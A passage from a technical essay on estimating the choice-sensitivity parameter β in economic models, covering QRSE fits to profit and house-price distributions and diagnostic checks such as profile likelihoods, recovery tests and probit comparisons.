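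However, the four inferred parameters were the trend and bias coefficients of two rules. β was known, and was set to 120 in the original model and 60 in the changed one. These values are less extreme than they sound because the shocks have a standard deviation of only 0.04. If the price beats its break-even value by 0.04, a rule with a bias of 0.2 earns 0.016 more than an otherwise identical rule with a bias of −0.2. In a choice between those two rules, 87% of traders would use the better one at β = 120 and 72% at β = 60. The test shows that a network can learn the forecasting rules when given the correct β, but someone studying a real market would not know that value.

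| Study | Model | Treatment of β |
|---|---|---|
| Kukacka and Barunik | Brock-Hommes | Estimated, in simulations and for six indices |
| Zila and Kukacka | Franke-Westerhoff | Fixed at 1 |
| Kukacka and Sacht | Macroeconomic switching | Estimated, in simulations and for the United States |
| Zhang and colleagues | Brock-Hommes | Fixed at 120, then at 60 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Franke-Westerhoff | Fixed at 0.8, then at 1 |

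The last row comes closest to a test of β with a neural network. It uses the version of the Franke-Westerhoff model in which traders respond to each group's past earnings. The attractiveness of fundamentalism is the difference in earnings times a weight, plus a constant that Zhang and colleagues fixed at 2.1. How strongly traders respond to earnings depends on β times the weight, and the weight was one of the three parameters that the network had to infer. But β is not redundant, because with the constant fixed it also determines the share of fundamentalists when earnings are equal, which is 84% at β = 0.8 and 89% at β = 1.

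The 98 returns gave the network very little information about the weight. The prior treated all weights between 0 and 15,000 as equally likely, so a 90% interval based on the prior alone covers 90% of that range. Given the data, the network's average 90% interval still covered about 87%. For the size of the chartists' random orders, the average interval covered only 23% to 26% of the prior range.

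Zhang and colleagues checked their intervals by testing whether the true values fell evenly across the posterior distributions in repeated simulations, and the results were mostly good. But a method that ignored the data and returned the prior would also pass this test, so an analyst also has to check how much narrower the posterior is than the prior.

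## Inferring the parameter from the distribution of market returns

Quantal response statistical equilibrium (QRSE) requires only a cross-section of outcomes, such as the profit rates of several thousand firms in one year or the growth of house prices across a country's regions, whereas the simulation methods all require a model that generates prices period by period. Ellis Scharfenaker and Duncan Foley introduced QRSE in 2017 for markets where nobody records who enters, leaves, buys or sells. The analyst infers the temperature T, or 1/β, from the shape of the distribution.

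### Deriving the distribution

Suppose a firm can enter or leave a market where the profit rate is x. Entering pays x − μ more than leaving, so μ is the profit rate at which the firm is indifferent. By the softmax rule,

P(enter, given x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − μ)/T))

If μ is 10% and T is 2 percentage points, a firm has a 73% probability of entering a market that earns 12% and a 12% probability of entering one that earns 6%.

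Entry adds supply and lowers the profit rate, while exit raises it. The model therefore limits how closely entry can be associated with high returns. Let D(x) be the probability of entering a market with profit rate x minus the probability of leaving it, which ranges from −1 if every firm leaves to 1 if every firm enters. The average of xD(x) over all markets cannot exceed δ. A smaller δ means that entry and exit even out profits more.

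Many distributions of x respect this limit. QRSE selects the one with the highest joint entropy of returns and actions, given the observed average return. Joint entropy is the entropy of x plus the average of H(x), where H(x) is the entropy of the choice between entering and leaving at return x. With multipliers ρ on the competition limit, γ on the average return and λ on the requirement that probabilities add up to one, the condition for a maximum is

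−ln f(x) − 1 + H(x) − λ − γx − ρxD(x) = 0

so the density of returns is

f(x) = exp(H(x) − γx − ρxD(x)) / Z

where Z makes the total probability one. The analyst searches for the values of T, μ, ρ and γ that bring this curve closest to the histogram of actual returns. For houses and shares, selling takes the place of entering and buying takes the place of leaving, because sales slow price growth and purchases speed it up.

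| Quantity | Meaning in the model | Effect on the density | Unit, if returns are in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | How far a return must be from μ before people respond reliably | Rounds the peak | Points |
| μ | Return at which both actions are equally likely | Sets where the peak bends | Points |
| ρ | Strength of competition | Thins the tails | Per point |
| γ | Adjustment that matches the average return | Skews the curve; negative values lengthen the right tail | Per point |

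The notation is easy to misread. The strength of competition is written β by Ömer (2018), in *Dynamics of the US Housing Market*, and γ by Scharfenaker (2019), in *Implications of Quantal Response Statistical Equilibrium*, so Ömer's β is not an inverse temperature. The scale of T also varies. Evans and Prokopenko set the payoffs of the two actions at x − μ and −(x − μ), which doubles the gap between them, and Wiener (2020), in *Labor Market Segmentation and Immigrant Competition*, does the same for wages. Their T must be twice as large to describe the same behaviour.

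### How temperature changes the shape

In the next table, μ and γ are zero, ρ is 1 per percentage point, and only T varies. Excess kurtosis measures how peaked and heavy-tailed a distribution is, and is zero for a Normal distribution.

| T (points) | Chance of selling at a return 1 point above μ | Standard deviation of returns | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.41 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 1.13 | 4.9 |
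| 1 | 73% | 1.23 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 62% | 1.54 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 55% | 2.30 | 0.2 |

At T = 0, everyone sells above μ and buys below it. The density is then proportional to exp(−ρ|x|), a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and straight sides on a logarithmic scale. Scharfenaker points out that returns still vary because competition does not remove every difference between markets. A wide spread of returns therefore does not by itself indicate imprecise choice.

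Raising T from 0 to 0.5 makes the distribution narrower, even though people choose less precisely. The term H(x) causes this by doubling the density at μ, where actions are unpredictable, relative to the far tails, where they are nearly certain. This effect comes from the maximum-entropy criterion, not from people's behavior. At higher temperatures, the weak response to returns has the larger effect, and the distribution becomes wider and rounder.

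### Separating temperature from competition and from plain dispersion

Scharfenaker shows that when T and ρ are both large, the density of returns approaches a Normal distribution with variance T/ρ. An analyst can then estimate the ratio from the data, but not T itself. For example, returns have a standard deviation of about 1 point whether T and ρ are both 5 or both 10, but their excess kurtosis is 0.04 in the first market and 0.01 in the second. Telling these markets apart would take roughly 100,000 independent returns. Yet the share of people who sell reaches 75% at 5.5 points above μ in the first market and at 11 points in the second.

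T also grows with the spread of returns. If every return doubles, the best-fitting T and μ double, ρ and γ halve, and the fit stays the same. Greater dispersion in returns, whatever its cause, would therefore raise the estimated T and lower the estimated ρ.

QRSE can fit the spread in price growth, and so yield a temperature, even when nobody's choices caused that spread. Suppose suburbs differ in measured price growth only because each median price comes from a few sales. If the resulting sampling errors are Normal with a standard deviation of 1 point, QRSE can fit them almost perfectly with large and roughly equal values of T and ρ.

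The analyst also cannot tell from the histogram which action goes with high returns, and can only settle this by choosing how to label the actions. The model has people sell when prices rise fastest, whereas the chartists in the switching models buy then.

Published studies usually support their estimates with a measure of fit called information distinguishability. In Ömer's results it equals exp(−K), where K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the observed and the fitted distribution, so 100% is a perfect match. The wrong distribution can still score highly. A Laplace distribution fitted to perfectly Normal returns scores 95%, and a Normal distribution fitted to perfectly Laplace returns scores 93%, although the two shapes correspond to opposite extremes of T. A score in the high nineties therefore shows that the fitted curve has about the right shape, which a model with four adjustable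 parameters can achieve fairly easily when the distribution has one peak.

### Profit rates and share returns

Scharfenaker and Foley first applied the method to company accounts from Compustat, a commercial database. They defined the profit rate as revenue minus operating costs, divided by total assets, and left out financial firms and government bodies. The data contain 285,698 observations on more than 24,000 listed North American firms from 1962 to 2014. For their example year, 1975, the fitted curve captured about 97% of the information in the observed distribution.

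The shape of these data makes T hard to measure. Scharfenaker and Semieniuk found that the profit rates of listed North American firms over the same period follow a Laplace distribution, which is the QRSE density at T = 0. Scharfenaker concedes that a temperature of zero may be difficult to distinguish from one slightly above it. The two differ in how round the top of the histogram is within about T of μ, and bins that wide obscure this difference. Ömer describes the choice of bin size as a general difficulty of the method.

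Scharfenaker later fitted the model to each year's returns on American shares from 1926 to 2018, using more than 3.5 million monthly observations. T stayed low but positive throughout. Before recessions, T tended to rise and the strength of competition fell. T tended to return to its trend afterwards. Scharfenaker suggests that heavier trading in booms makes investors less attentive.

But a wider spread of returns also produces a higher T with weaker competition, even if attention does not change. Dividing T by each year's standard deviation of returns would give a first idea of how much of the movement in T remains after accounting for the spread.

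The model also estimates the probabilities that investors buy and sell, and Scharfenaker finds that they are far more likely to buy than to sell before a recession. Since every purchase of a share is also a sale, these probabilities cannot be proportions of trades. At best they describe how many people would like to trade at the current price, which cannot be observed directly from prices or completed transactions.

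### American house prices, 2000 to 2015

Ömer applied QRSE to the monthly percentage growth of inflation-adjusted house prices, pooling all regions and months within each of six periods. One set of estimates uses the Case-Shiller index for 20 large metropolitan areas. The other uses an index from Freddie Mac, a mortgage finance company, for 367 metropolitan areas and the District of Columbia. The fits are between 96% and 99%.

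| Period | T, Case-Shiller | T, Freddie Mac | μ, Case-Shiller | μ, Freddie Mac | Probability of selling, Case-Shiller | Probability of selling, Freddie Mac |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | 1.82 | 0.94 | −1.07 | −1.64 | 68% | 88% |
| 2004–2006 | 1.47 | 2.50 | −0.62 | −4.70 | 64% | 88% |
| January 2007–June 2008 | 1.25 | 0.93 | 1.36 | 2.79 | 9% | 4% |
| July 2008–December 2009 | 1.29 | 0.86 | 0.52 | −0.35 | 36% | 49% |
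| 2010–2012 | 0.70 | 1.95 | −0.60 | −5.17 | 60% | 92% |
| 2013–2015 | 1.74 | 2.05 | −0.83 | −4.09 | 68% | 89% |

In the first Case-Shiller estimate, T = 1.82 and μ = −1.07, so the probability of selling reaches 95% only when real house prices grow by 4.3% a month, or about 66% a year. Average growth in that period was 0.39% a month. The predicted response to such rapid growth therefore comes from extending the softmax curve beyond most of the data.

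From the first period to the second, when the housing boom was at its height, T falls in the large-city index and more than doubles in the wider one. Ömer suggests that optimism made sellers in the large cities more responsive to rising prices, while people in the areas covered by the wider index became less responsive. Each explanation could be right for its own index, since the two cover different places. But neither has been tested, because the method allows an explanation for a change in either direction. In both indices, T was lower during the first part of the crash than in 2004–2006.

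The Freddie Mac estimates of μ are also implausible. A μ of −4.70 implies that people are indifferent between buying and selling when real prices fall at a rate of 44% a year. The likely cause is that, when nearly all the observed growth rates lie above μ, the lower half of the response curve is mostly unobserved, and a lower μ with a higher T gives similar probabilities over the observed range. Between the first two periods, T rose from 0.94 to 2.50, yet the model's probability of selling at the average growth rate stayed at 89% and the strength of competition barely changed, from 10.12 to 10.02. The higher T mostly reflects a wider spread of growth rates across places and months.

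One of Ömer's main conclusions is that competition between buyers and sellers lost much of its stabilising force in 2004–2006, which allowed the bubble to grow. Ömer cites both the Case-Shiller and Freddie Mac indices, but the Freddie Mac data weaken this conclusion. The strength of competition falls from 4.41 to 1.49 in the Case-Shiller data but by only 1% in the Freddie Mac data.

### Greater Sydney, 2006 to 2019

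Evans and Prokopenko took the rolling median house price in each area of Greater Sydney, calculated quarterly growth rates and fitted a separate distribution for every year. Their version of QRSE adds a default, which is the probability that people would choose each action before looking at current returns. They compared a default of 50% for each action with one that carries over the previous year's estimated probabilities. They also tried the average of all earlier years and, mainly for illustration, two extreme defaults of 99% buy and 99% sell.

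The fits range from 84% to 98% with the uniform default. The previous-year default gives fits within one percentage point of these in ten of the fourteen years. The table shows the other four years and 2012.

| Year | Uniform default | Previous-year default | 99% buy | 99% sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 95% | 78% | 95% | 95% |
| 2012 | 96% | 96% | 6% | 8% |
| 2014 | 98% | 74% | 71% | 98% |
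| 2016 | 84% | 95% | 70% | 95% |
| 2018 | 88% | 85% | 82% | 91% |

Evans and Prokopenko cite the improvement in 2016, when the market was turning, as evidence that defaults based on the past are useful in crises and reversals, but the rest of the table does not support this. The previous-year default fits worse in 2008, 2014 and 2018, and in 2016 the arbitrary assumption that everybody is 99% inclined to sell fits equally well.

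In fact, none of these differences can be evidence about people's beliefs. With two actions, a default that gives selling a probability of p has the same effect on choices as a uniform default with an indifference point of

μ − (T/2) ln[p/(1 − p)]

Evans and Prokopenko acknowledge this equivalence. Because they estimate μ freely, every default allows the same set of densities and therefore has the same best possible fit in a given year. The 99% sell default, for example, only requires μ to be 2.3T higher. Where the reported fits differ, the computer search must have stopped at a worse solution or met a limit on the values it could try. The uniform version could also have reached 95% in 2016, with the same T as the previous-year version and a different μ. Evans and Prokopenko mention that a default can help or harm the search by changing where it starts, which appears to be its only effect.

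The same argument applies to Evans and Prokopenko's interpretation of T. They find that T peaks in years of fast growth, such as 2015, and is low when the market reverses in 2016. They explain that people can rely on their existing beliefs in a boom, whereas a reversal forces them to pay attention to current returns. This is a reasonable account of how home buyers might behave, but the estimates do not establish it. Replacing their default with a uniform one leaves the best-fit T and the probability of selling at every growth rate unchanged, but a high T then means that people choose at random, and past beliefs play no part. Evans and Prokopenko assume the connection with past beliefs when they choose the default. They take that default from the previous year's fit, because nobody observed how many people wanted to buy or sell.

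A simpler explanation for the peak is that growth may have differed more between areas in 2015 than in other years, which alone would raise T. The log-likelihoods are some evidence that it did. With the uniform default, the log-likelihood for 2015 is the second lowest of the fourteen years even though the fit is 96%. More scattered growth rates would produce this result if the number of observations was about the same each year.

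### The case for the method

The strongest argument for QRSE is the lack of alternatives, since records of individual decisions rarely cover a whole market, while distributions of returns are easy to obtain. The method also improves on fitting a Laplace or similar curve without modelling behaviour. Scharfenaker argues that such curves imply that firms aim for a target profit rate and are equally disappointed to end up above or below it. In QRSE, firms simply want more profit, and competition between them keeps profit rates close together.

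Scharfenaker (2020), in *Statistical Equilibrium Methods in Analytical Political Economy*, defends the maximum-entropy approach against a rival approach that derives the same kinds of distribution from random processes. The rival approach has to specify how each firm's profit rate changes from moment to moment, whereas maximum entropy needs only the constraints. A poor fit would show that some constraint is wrong or missing.

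A good fit is much less informative, because rival models also fit well. For example, if each firm's profit rate drifts towards the average at a constant speed and is subject to random shocks, profit rates settle into a Laplace distribution. The drift may well come from competition, but the model has no softmax rule and no temperature. A histogram of profit rates cannot distinguish QRSE from this process if both predict the same curve.

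Davis and de Souza studied entry and exit among American non-financial companies since 1970 and found that the departure of unprofitable firms helps to stabilise profit rates. This gives some outside support to the assumption that competition, which ρ describes in the model, stabilises returns. It provides little information about T, since a firm that fails has not chosen to leave by comparing payoffs.

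Weber (2023), in *Asymmetric Perception of Firm Entry and Exit*, extends the method by giving entry and exit separate indifference points and temperatures. Separate temperatures are more realistic, because closing a factory is a different decision from opening one. But they also add parameters to estimate from the same histogram, and T is already hard to separate from ρ and μ. Theodosio and Weber (2023) use QRSE to teach students about equilibrium as a distribution instead of a single price.

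Counts of firms entering and leaving each industry, matched to that industry's profit rate, would help far more. Analysts could then estimate T directly from how entry responds to profit, as they would from any other observed choice, and use the distribution of returns only to infer the strength of competition.

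## Checking a fitted value before using it

All of these methods can produce a value of β from data that contain almost no information about it. Before using the fitted value in a forecast or a policy experiment, an analyst can run six checks. The first two show whether the data could determine β if the model were right, and the other four show how much the fitted value depends on that assumption.

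### Plot the best fit at each value of β

A single estimate with a standard error hides the shape of the likelihood, and for β the shape matters more than the peak. Hess, Bunch and Daly (2025), in *Get me out of this hole*, explain how to trace it with a profile likelihood:

1. Estimate all the parameters in the usual way and record the log-likelihood.
2. Choose evenly spaced values of β on both sides of the estimate, for instance up to four standard errors away.
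3. Fix β at each of these values in turn, re-estimate all the other parameters, and record the log-likelihood again.
4. Plot the results against β. The values whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum form a 95% interval.

In the earlier example of 99 correct choices in 100 with a payoff gap of 1, the estimate is 4.6 and the standard error is 1.0, which suggests an interval from 2.6 to 6.6. The likelihood gives an interval from 3.1 to 7.5. If the standard error were reliable, the log-likelihood would fall by 1.92 at both ends of the first interval, but it falls by 4.0 at the lower end and only 1.1 at the upper end.

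The check can fail in several ways. If the curve rises and then stays level, the data give only a lower bound on β, and the analyst should run any later calculation at both that bound and a very large β. The plot should therefore extend well beyond four standard errors to the right. If the curve is level everywhere, the data contain no information about β, and a longer series of the same kind may not help. In *Full-Information Estimation of Heterogeneous Agent Models Using Macro and Micro Data* (2021), the likelihood of one parameter is flat when the estimation uses only aggregate data, and adding data on individuals sharpens the peak for another parameter.

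A point on the curve may also lie above the original estimate. This means the search stopped too early, as it probably did for the quarterly S&P 500 model of Hommes and in 't Veld. Hess and colleagues restart the search from every such point with all parameters free, and repeat this until they find no better point. In their examples, the restarts led to better solutions that could have substantially different policy implications.

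A simulated likelihood can have a curved profile even when the model is not identified. Chiou and Walker show in *Masking Identification of Discrete Choice Models under Simulation Methods* that a small number of random draws can make such a model look identified. The analyst should therefore repeat the plot with many more draws and check that the peak stays in the same place.

### Simulate data at the fitted value and estimate β again

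In a recovery test, the analyst sets β to its fitted value, simulates many data sets as large as the real one, and runs the same estimation program on each. For the 100 choices above, the analyst can calculate the result by hand using simple probability. The values in the table are for a true β of 4.6.

| Mistakes in 100 choices | Estimate of β | Share of simulated data sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no finite value | 37% |
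| 1 | 4.6 | 37% |
| 2 | 3.9 | 18% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 6% |
| 4 or more | 3.2 or less | 2% |

More than a third of the data sets have no finite estimate, so a program with an upper search limit would return that limit as the estimate. When the true β is 1, by contrast, about 95% of the estimates lie between 0.6 and 1.5.

Simulating data at other values of β also helps. An estimate of 4.6 occurs in 15% of the data sets when the true β is 3.5 and in 19% when it is 6, so one such estimate hardly rules out either value.

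The analyst should fit the simulated data using the same search limits and starting points as for the real data. Kukacka and Barunik instead centred their search range on the true value, which is unknown for real data. Some of the simulated data should come from a model without switching. If the program finds a positive β there too, a positive estimate from the real data is not evidence of switching. Tests on price data often make the opposite error and miss switching even when every simulated sample contains it.

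### Look for different values of β in one population

A recovery test usually assumes that everyone has the same β. In the earlier example, half the group has a β of 0.5 and the other half a β of 5. At a payoff gap of 1, the low-β half chooses the better option 62.2% of the time and the high-β half 99.3%. The average is 80.8%, which a softmax rule with a single β fits at β = 1.44. At a gap of 0.2, the two halves choose the better option 52.5% and 73.1% of the time, and the pooled β is 2.62.

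| Payoff gap | Share choosing the better option | Pooled β | Share predicted by the β from a gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62.8% | 2.62 | 62.8% |
| 1 | 80.8% | 1.44 | 93.2% |
| 5 | 96.2% | 0.65 | over 99.99% |

Someone who estimated β at the small gap and applied it at a gap of 1 would expect 7% of choices to be mistakes, but the true figure is 19%. The pooled β falls from about 2.75 for very small gaps towards 0.5 for very large ones.

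The simplest check is to estimate β separately for small and large gaps. A β that falls as the gap grows suggests a mixed population, although it could also mean that the softmax curve has the wrong shape. Repeated choices by the same people help distinguish these explanations. If each person chooses twice at a gap of 1 and everyone has a β of 1.44, 3.7% of people make a mistake both times. In the mixed population, 7.1% do, because the mistakes are concentrated in one group.

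In *Generalizing Heterogeneous Dynamic Heuristic Selection*, Galanis, Kollias and colleagues (2022) looked for differences in β between students in the Amsterdam fund experiment by letting it follow a normal distribution. The standard deviation of β was 62% of its mean for three stock-index funds, 17% for four index funds, 3% for four simulated funds and zero for three simulated funds. If sensitivity were a stable personal trait, we would expect more similar figures from students at one university, but the 62% estimate is imprecise.

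The normal distribution also implies that, with three index funds, about 5% of students have a negative β and prefer the fund that has just done worse. The model therefore never predicts that everyone will choose the better fund, however large the payoff gap. A distribution that allows only positive values would avoid this.

### Replace the softmax curve

The usual alternative to the softmax rule is probit, which assumes that hidden tastes follow a normal distribution instead of a Gumbel distribution. With two options, the probability of choosing a becomes

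P(a) = Φ(bΔ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z, Δ is the payoff gap and b is the probit sensitivity. Galanis and colleagues find that the two curves are closest when β is 1.702 times b, and that the probabilities then never differ by more than 0.0095. A reader who mistakes a probit coefficient for a softmax β will therefore underestimate sensitivity by about 40%.

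The two curves disagree more about rare mistakes. When bΔ is 4, probit predicts about 3 mistakes in 100,000 choices and softmax about 110. This difference matters to anyone who uses β to predict how often people make very expensive errors. In the Vienna matching pennies experiment, very large errors were more common than softmax implies, so probit would have underpredicted them even more.

With more options, probit can also let hidden tastes for similar options be correlated, which removes the assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Galanis and colleagues compared the two models on the fund choices using the AIC, where lower is better.

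| Funds on offer | AIC, softmax | AIC, probit | AIC, probit with varying β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three simulated | 1,310.5 | 1,313.0 | 1,315.0 |
| Three stock-index | 313.8 | 305.3 | 290.0 |
| Four simulated | 776.4 | 575.2 | 552.0 |
| Four stock-index | 839.1 | 715.3 | 710.2 |

With four funds, probit fits far better than softmax, but the basic probit model had five more parameters than the softmax model, whose only parameter was β. A softmax model with a constant for each fund, or a nested logit, might have closed much of the gap. The last model for four simulated funds also needs its own profile plot, because three of the five parameters that describe its correlations are estimated at 0.000.

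The choice of curve can determine whether people seem to respond to payoff. For the four simulated funds, the softmax β is not significantly different from zero (0.031, standard error 0.022), but the probit sensitivity clearly is (0.041, standard error 0.010).

Galanis and colleagues also use probit in Brock and Hommes's goods market model. They report β on a common scale, and the softmax β is 1.7 times the reported number. As β rises, the steady price becomes unstable at almost the same point under both rules, 0.47 for softmax and 0.48 for probit, and the price then alternates between two levels. At high β, both versions become chaotic.

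In between, the two versions differ. At β = 1.7 on this scale, the softmax version repeats a cycle of four prices, while the probit version is chaotic, although it can look like the softmax version for dozens of periods before it becomes irregular. A difference of less than one percentage point in choice probabilities is enough to produce these different outcomes. A higher β therefore destabilises this market under either curve, but a prediction of regular cycles at a particular β depends on which curve is used.

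### Ask whether hidden information could produce the same data

Gradual switching between strategies can also occur when nobody chooses at random. In *Structural Estimation of Behavioral Heterogeneity* (Shi and Zheng, 2018), every trader uses the strategy with the higher expected profit, and traders differ only in their noisy private signals about the fundamental value of shares.

A trader considering the fundamental strategy combines this signal with last month's publicly known value to estimate the current value, and expects the price to move to that estimate. Under the chartist strategy, the trader expects a return equal to the trend, which is the gap between the last price and its 12-month average. Traders take larger positions when they expect larger returns, so expected profit is the squared expected return multiplied by η for the fundamental strategy and by τ for the chartist one.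 A trader therefore prefers the chartist strategy when the expected fundamental return is smaller in absolute value than √(τ/η) times the size of the trend.

Shi and Zheng's estimates for the S&P 500 from 1991 to 2013 are 0.102 for η and 0.612 for τ, so √(τ/η) is 2.45. If the price is 1% above its 12-month average, traders who expect a fundamental return of less than 2.45% in either direction become chartists. The estimates also imply that traders' expectations have a standard deviation of about 0.68 percentage points, which gives these shares:

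| Average mispricing that traders perceive | Share of chartists |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 2% | 75% |
| 2.45% | 50% |
| 3% | 21% |
| 4% | 1% |

A softmax curve with β = 2.5 per percentage point of mispricing matches the share in every row to within about one percentage point. An analyst who saw only these shares could mistake this β for a measure of bounded rationality, when it reflects how much traders' information differs.

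A rise in this β could result from either better or worse information. If the noise in the signals halved and the other parameters stayed the same, β would rise to 3.6. If the noise doubled, β would also rise slightly, to about 2.7, because traders would give their poor signals less weight and agree more with one another.

Shi and Zheng prove that their model's parameters can be identified, which few studies of such markets do. When the trend is zero, the chartist strategy has no expected profit and everybody uses the fundamental one. Returns in those months identify η and the precision of the signals. Months in which traders see no mispricing on average then identify τ. Since neither condition holds exactly, they give more weight to months that come close.

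Their specification test does not reject the model at the 5% level in any of three periods between 1911 and 2013, but it rejects versions with only one strategy at the 1% level. However, the test mainly compares the distributions of predicted and actual returns, and the model predicts the timing of returns poorly. The correlation between predicted and actual monthly returns is 0.05 for 1991 to 2013 and between 0.11 and 0.12 for the two earlier periods. In two of the three periods, the rejected chartist-only version has a higher correlation than the full model. These results show that hidden information is a possible explanation of switching, but give little reason to prefer it to noisy choice.

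Recording each trader's forecast along with their choice of strategy would provide better evidence. If hidden information is the cause, choices should look almost free of noise once the analyst calculates payoffs from each trader's own forecast.

### Test the value on new data and at different stakes

A good fit to the data used to estimate β is weak evidence that the estimate will predict other data. With individual choices, the analyst can estimate β from some of the people and predict the choices of the rest. With a price series, the test period has to come after the estimation period. β improves the forecast only if the predictions beat two simple benchmarks, constant shares and the assumption that everyone repeats their last choice.

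Changing the stakes is a harder test of a fitted β than trying it on new people in the same setting. In the earlier example, doubling the payoffs should raise the share choosing the better fund from 73% to 88% if β is fixed, but leave it at 73% if the amount of randomness is fixed. With 100 independent choices, the standard error of the share is 3 to 4 percentage points, so a small experiment can distinguish the two predictions. The matching pennies experiment quadrupled the stakes and did not find the effects that a fixed β predicts. If β multiplies past returns, the test should also vary how well past returns predict future ones, because that alone can change the fitted value.

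These tests matter most when the model is used to predict the effect of a policy. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy may no longer hold under another, because people adapt their behaviour to the new rules. The same could happen to a fitted β, since a tax on trading, a new disclosure rule or a simpler menu of funds may change how carefully people compare their options. A simulation that keeps β fixed leaves out this effect.

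If noise in choice comes from the cost of information, as rational inattention assumes, the analyst can hold that cost fixed, or change it by a known amount, and calculate the new choice probabilities. Suppose the hidden quality of a new fund is worth 1 more or 1 less than that of the current fund, with equal probability, and the new fund's visible fee is 0.2 higher. With an information cost of T = 1, 31% of investors choose the new fund, compared with 50% if the fees are equal. Fitting a softmax rule to the fees alone gives a β of 4.1.

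Now a regulator makes quality easier to investigate, which halves T. There are three ways to predict the share that will choose the new fund:

| Method | Predicted share |
|---|---|
| Keep the fitted β at 4.1 | 31% |
| Double β because T has halved | 16% |
| Solve the attention problem again with T = 0.5 | 42% |

If the attention model is right, the fitted response to fees falls from 4.1 to 1.5, because investors who can check quality rely less on the fee. Doubling β gives a worse prediction than leaving it unchanged.

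The reply works only if the analyst knows how the policy affects T and has the right formula for the cost of information. Choice data in which visible and hidden payoffs vary separately can provide some of this knowledge, but a price series cannot. Without it, it is safest to run the policy experiment over the whole range of β that the profile plot did not rule out, and to extend that range if the policy could change attention. If the recommended policy changes within the range, the data do not support the recommendation.

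### What to report with a value of β

- The choice formula, including any defaults, constants or share of people who do not reconsider in each period.
- The payoff and its unit, and whether the model squares, sums or averages past performance.
- The payoff gap at which 90% of people choose the better of two options, next to the gaps that are typical in the data.
- Whether the analyst estimated β or fixed it, and why.
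- The profile interval, with a clear statement if it has no upper limit.
- The spread of estimates in a recovery test, and the search limits.
- How β changes between small and large payoff gaps, between people, and under probit.
- The result of any test on new data, and the range of stakes that the data cover.
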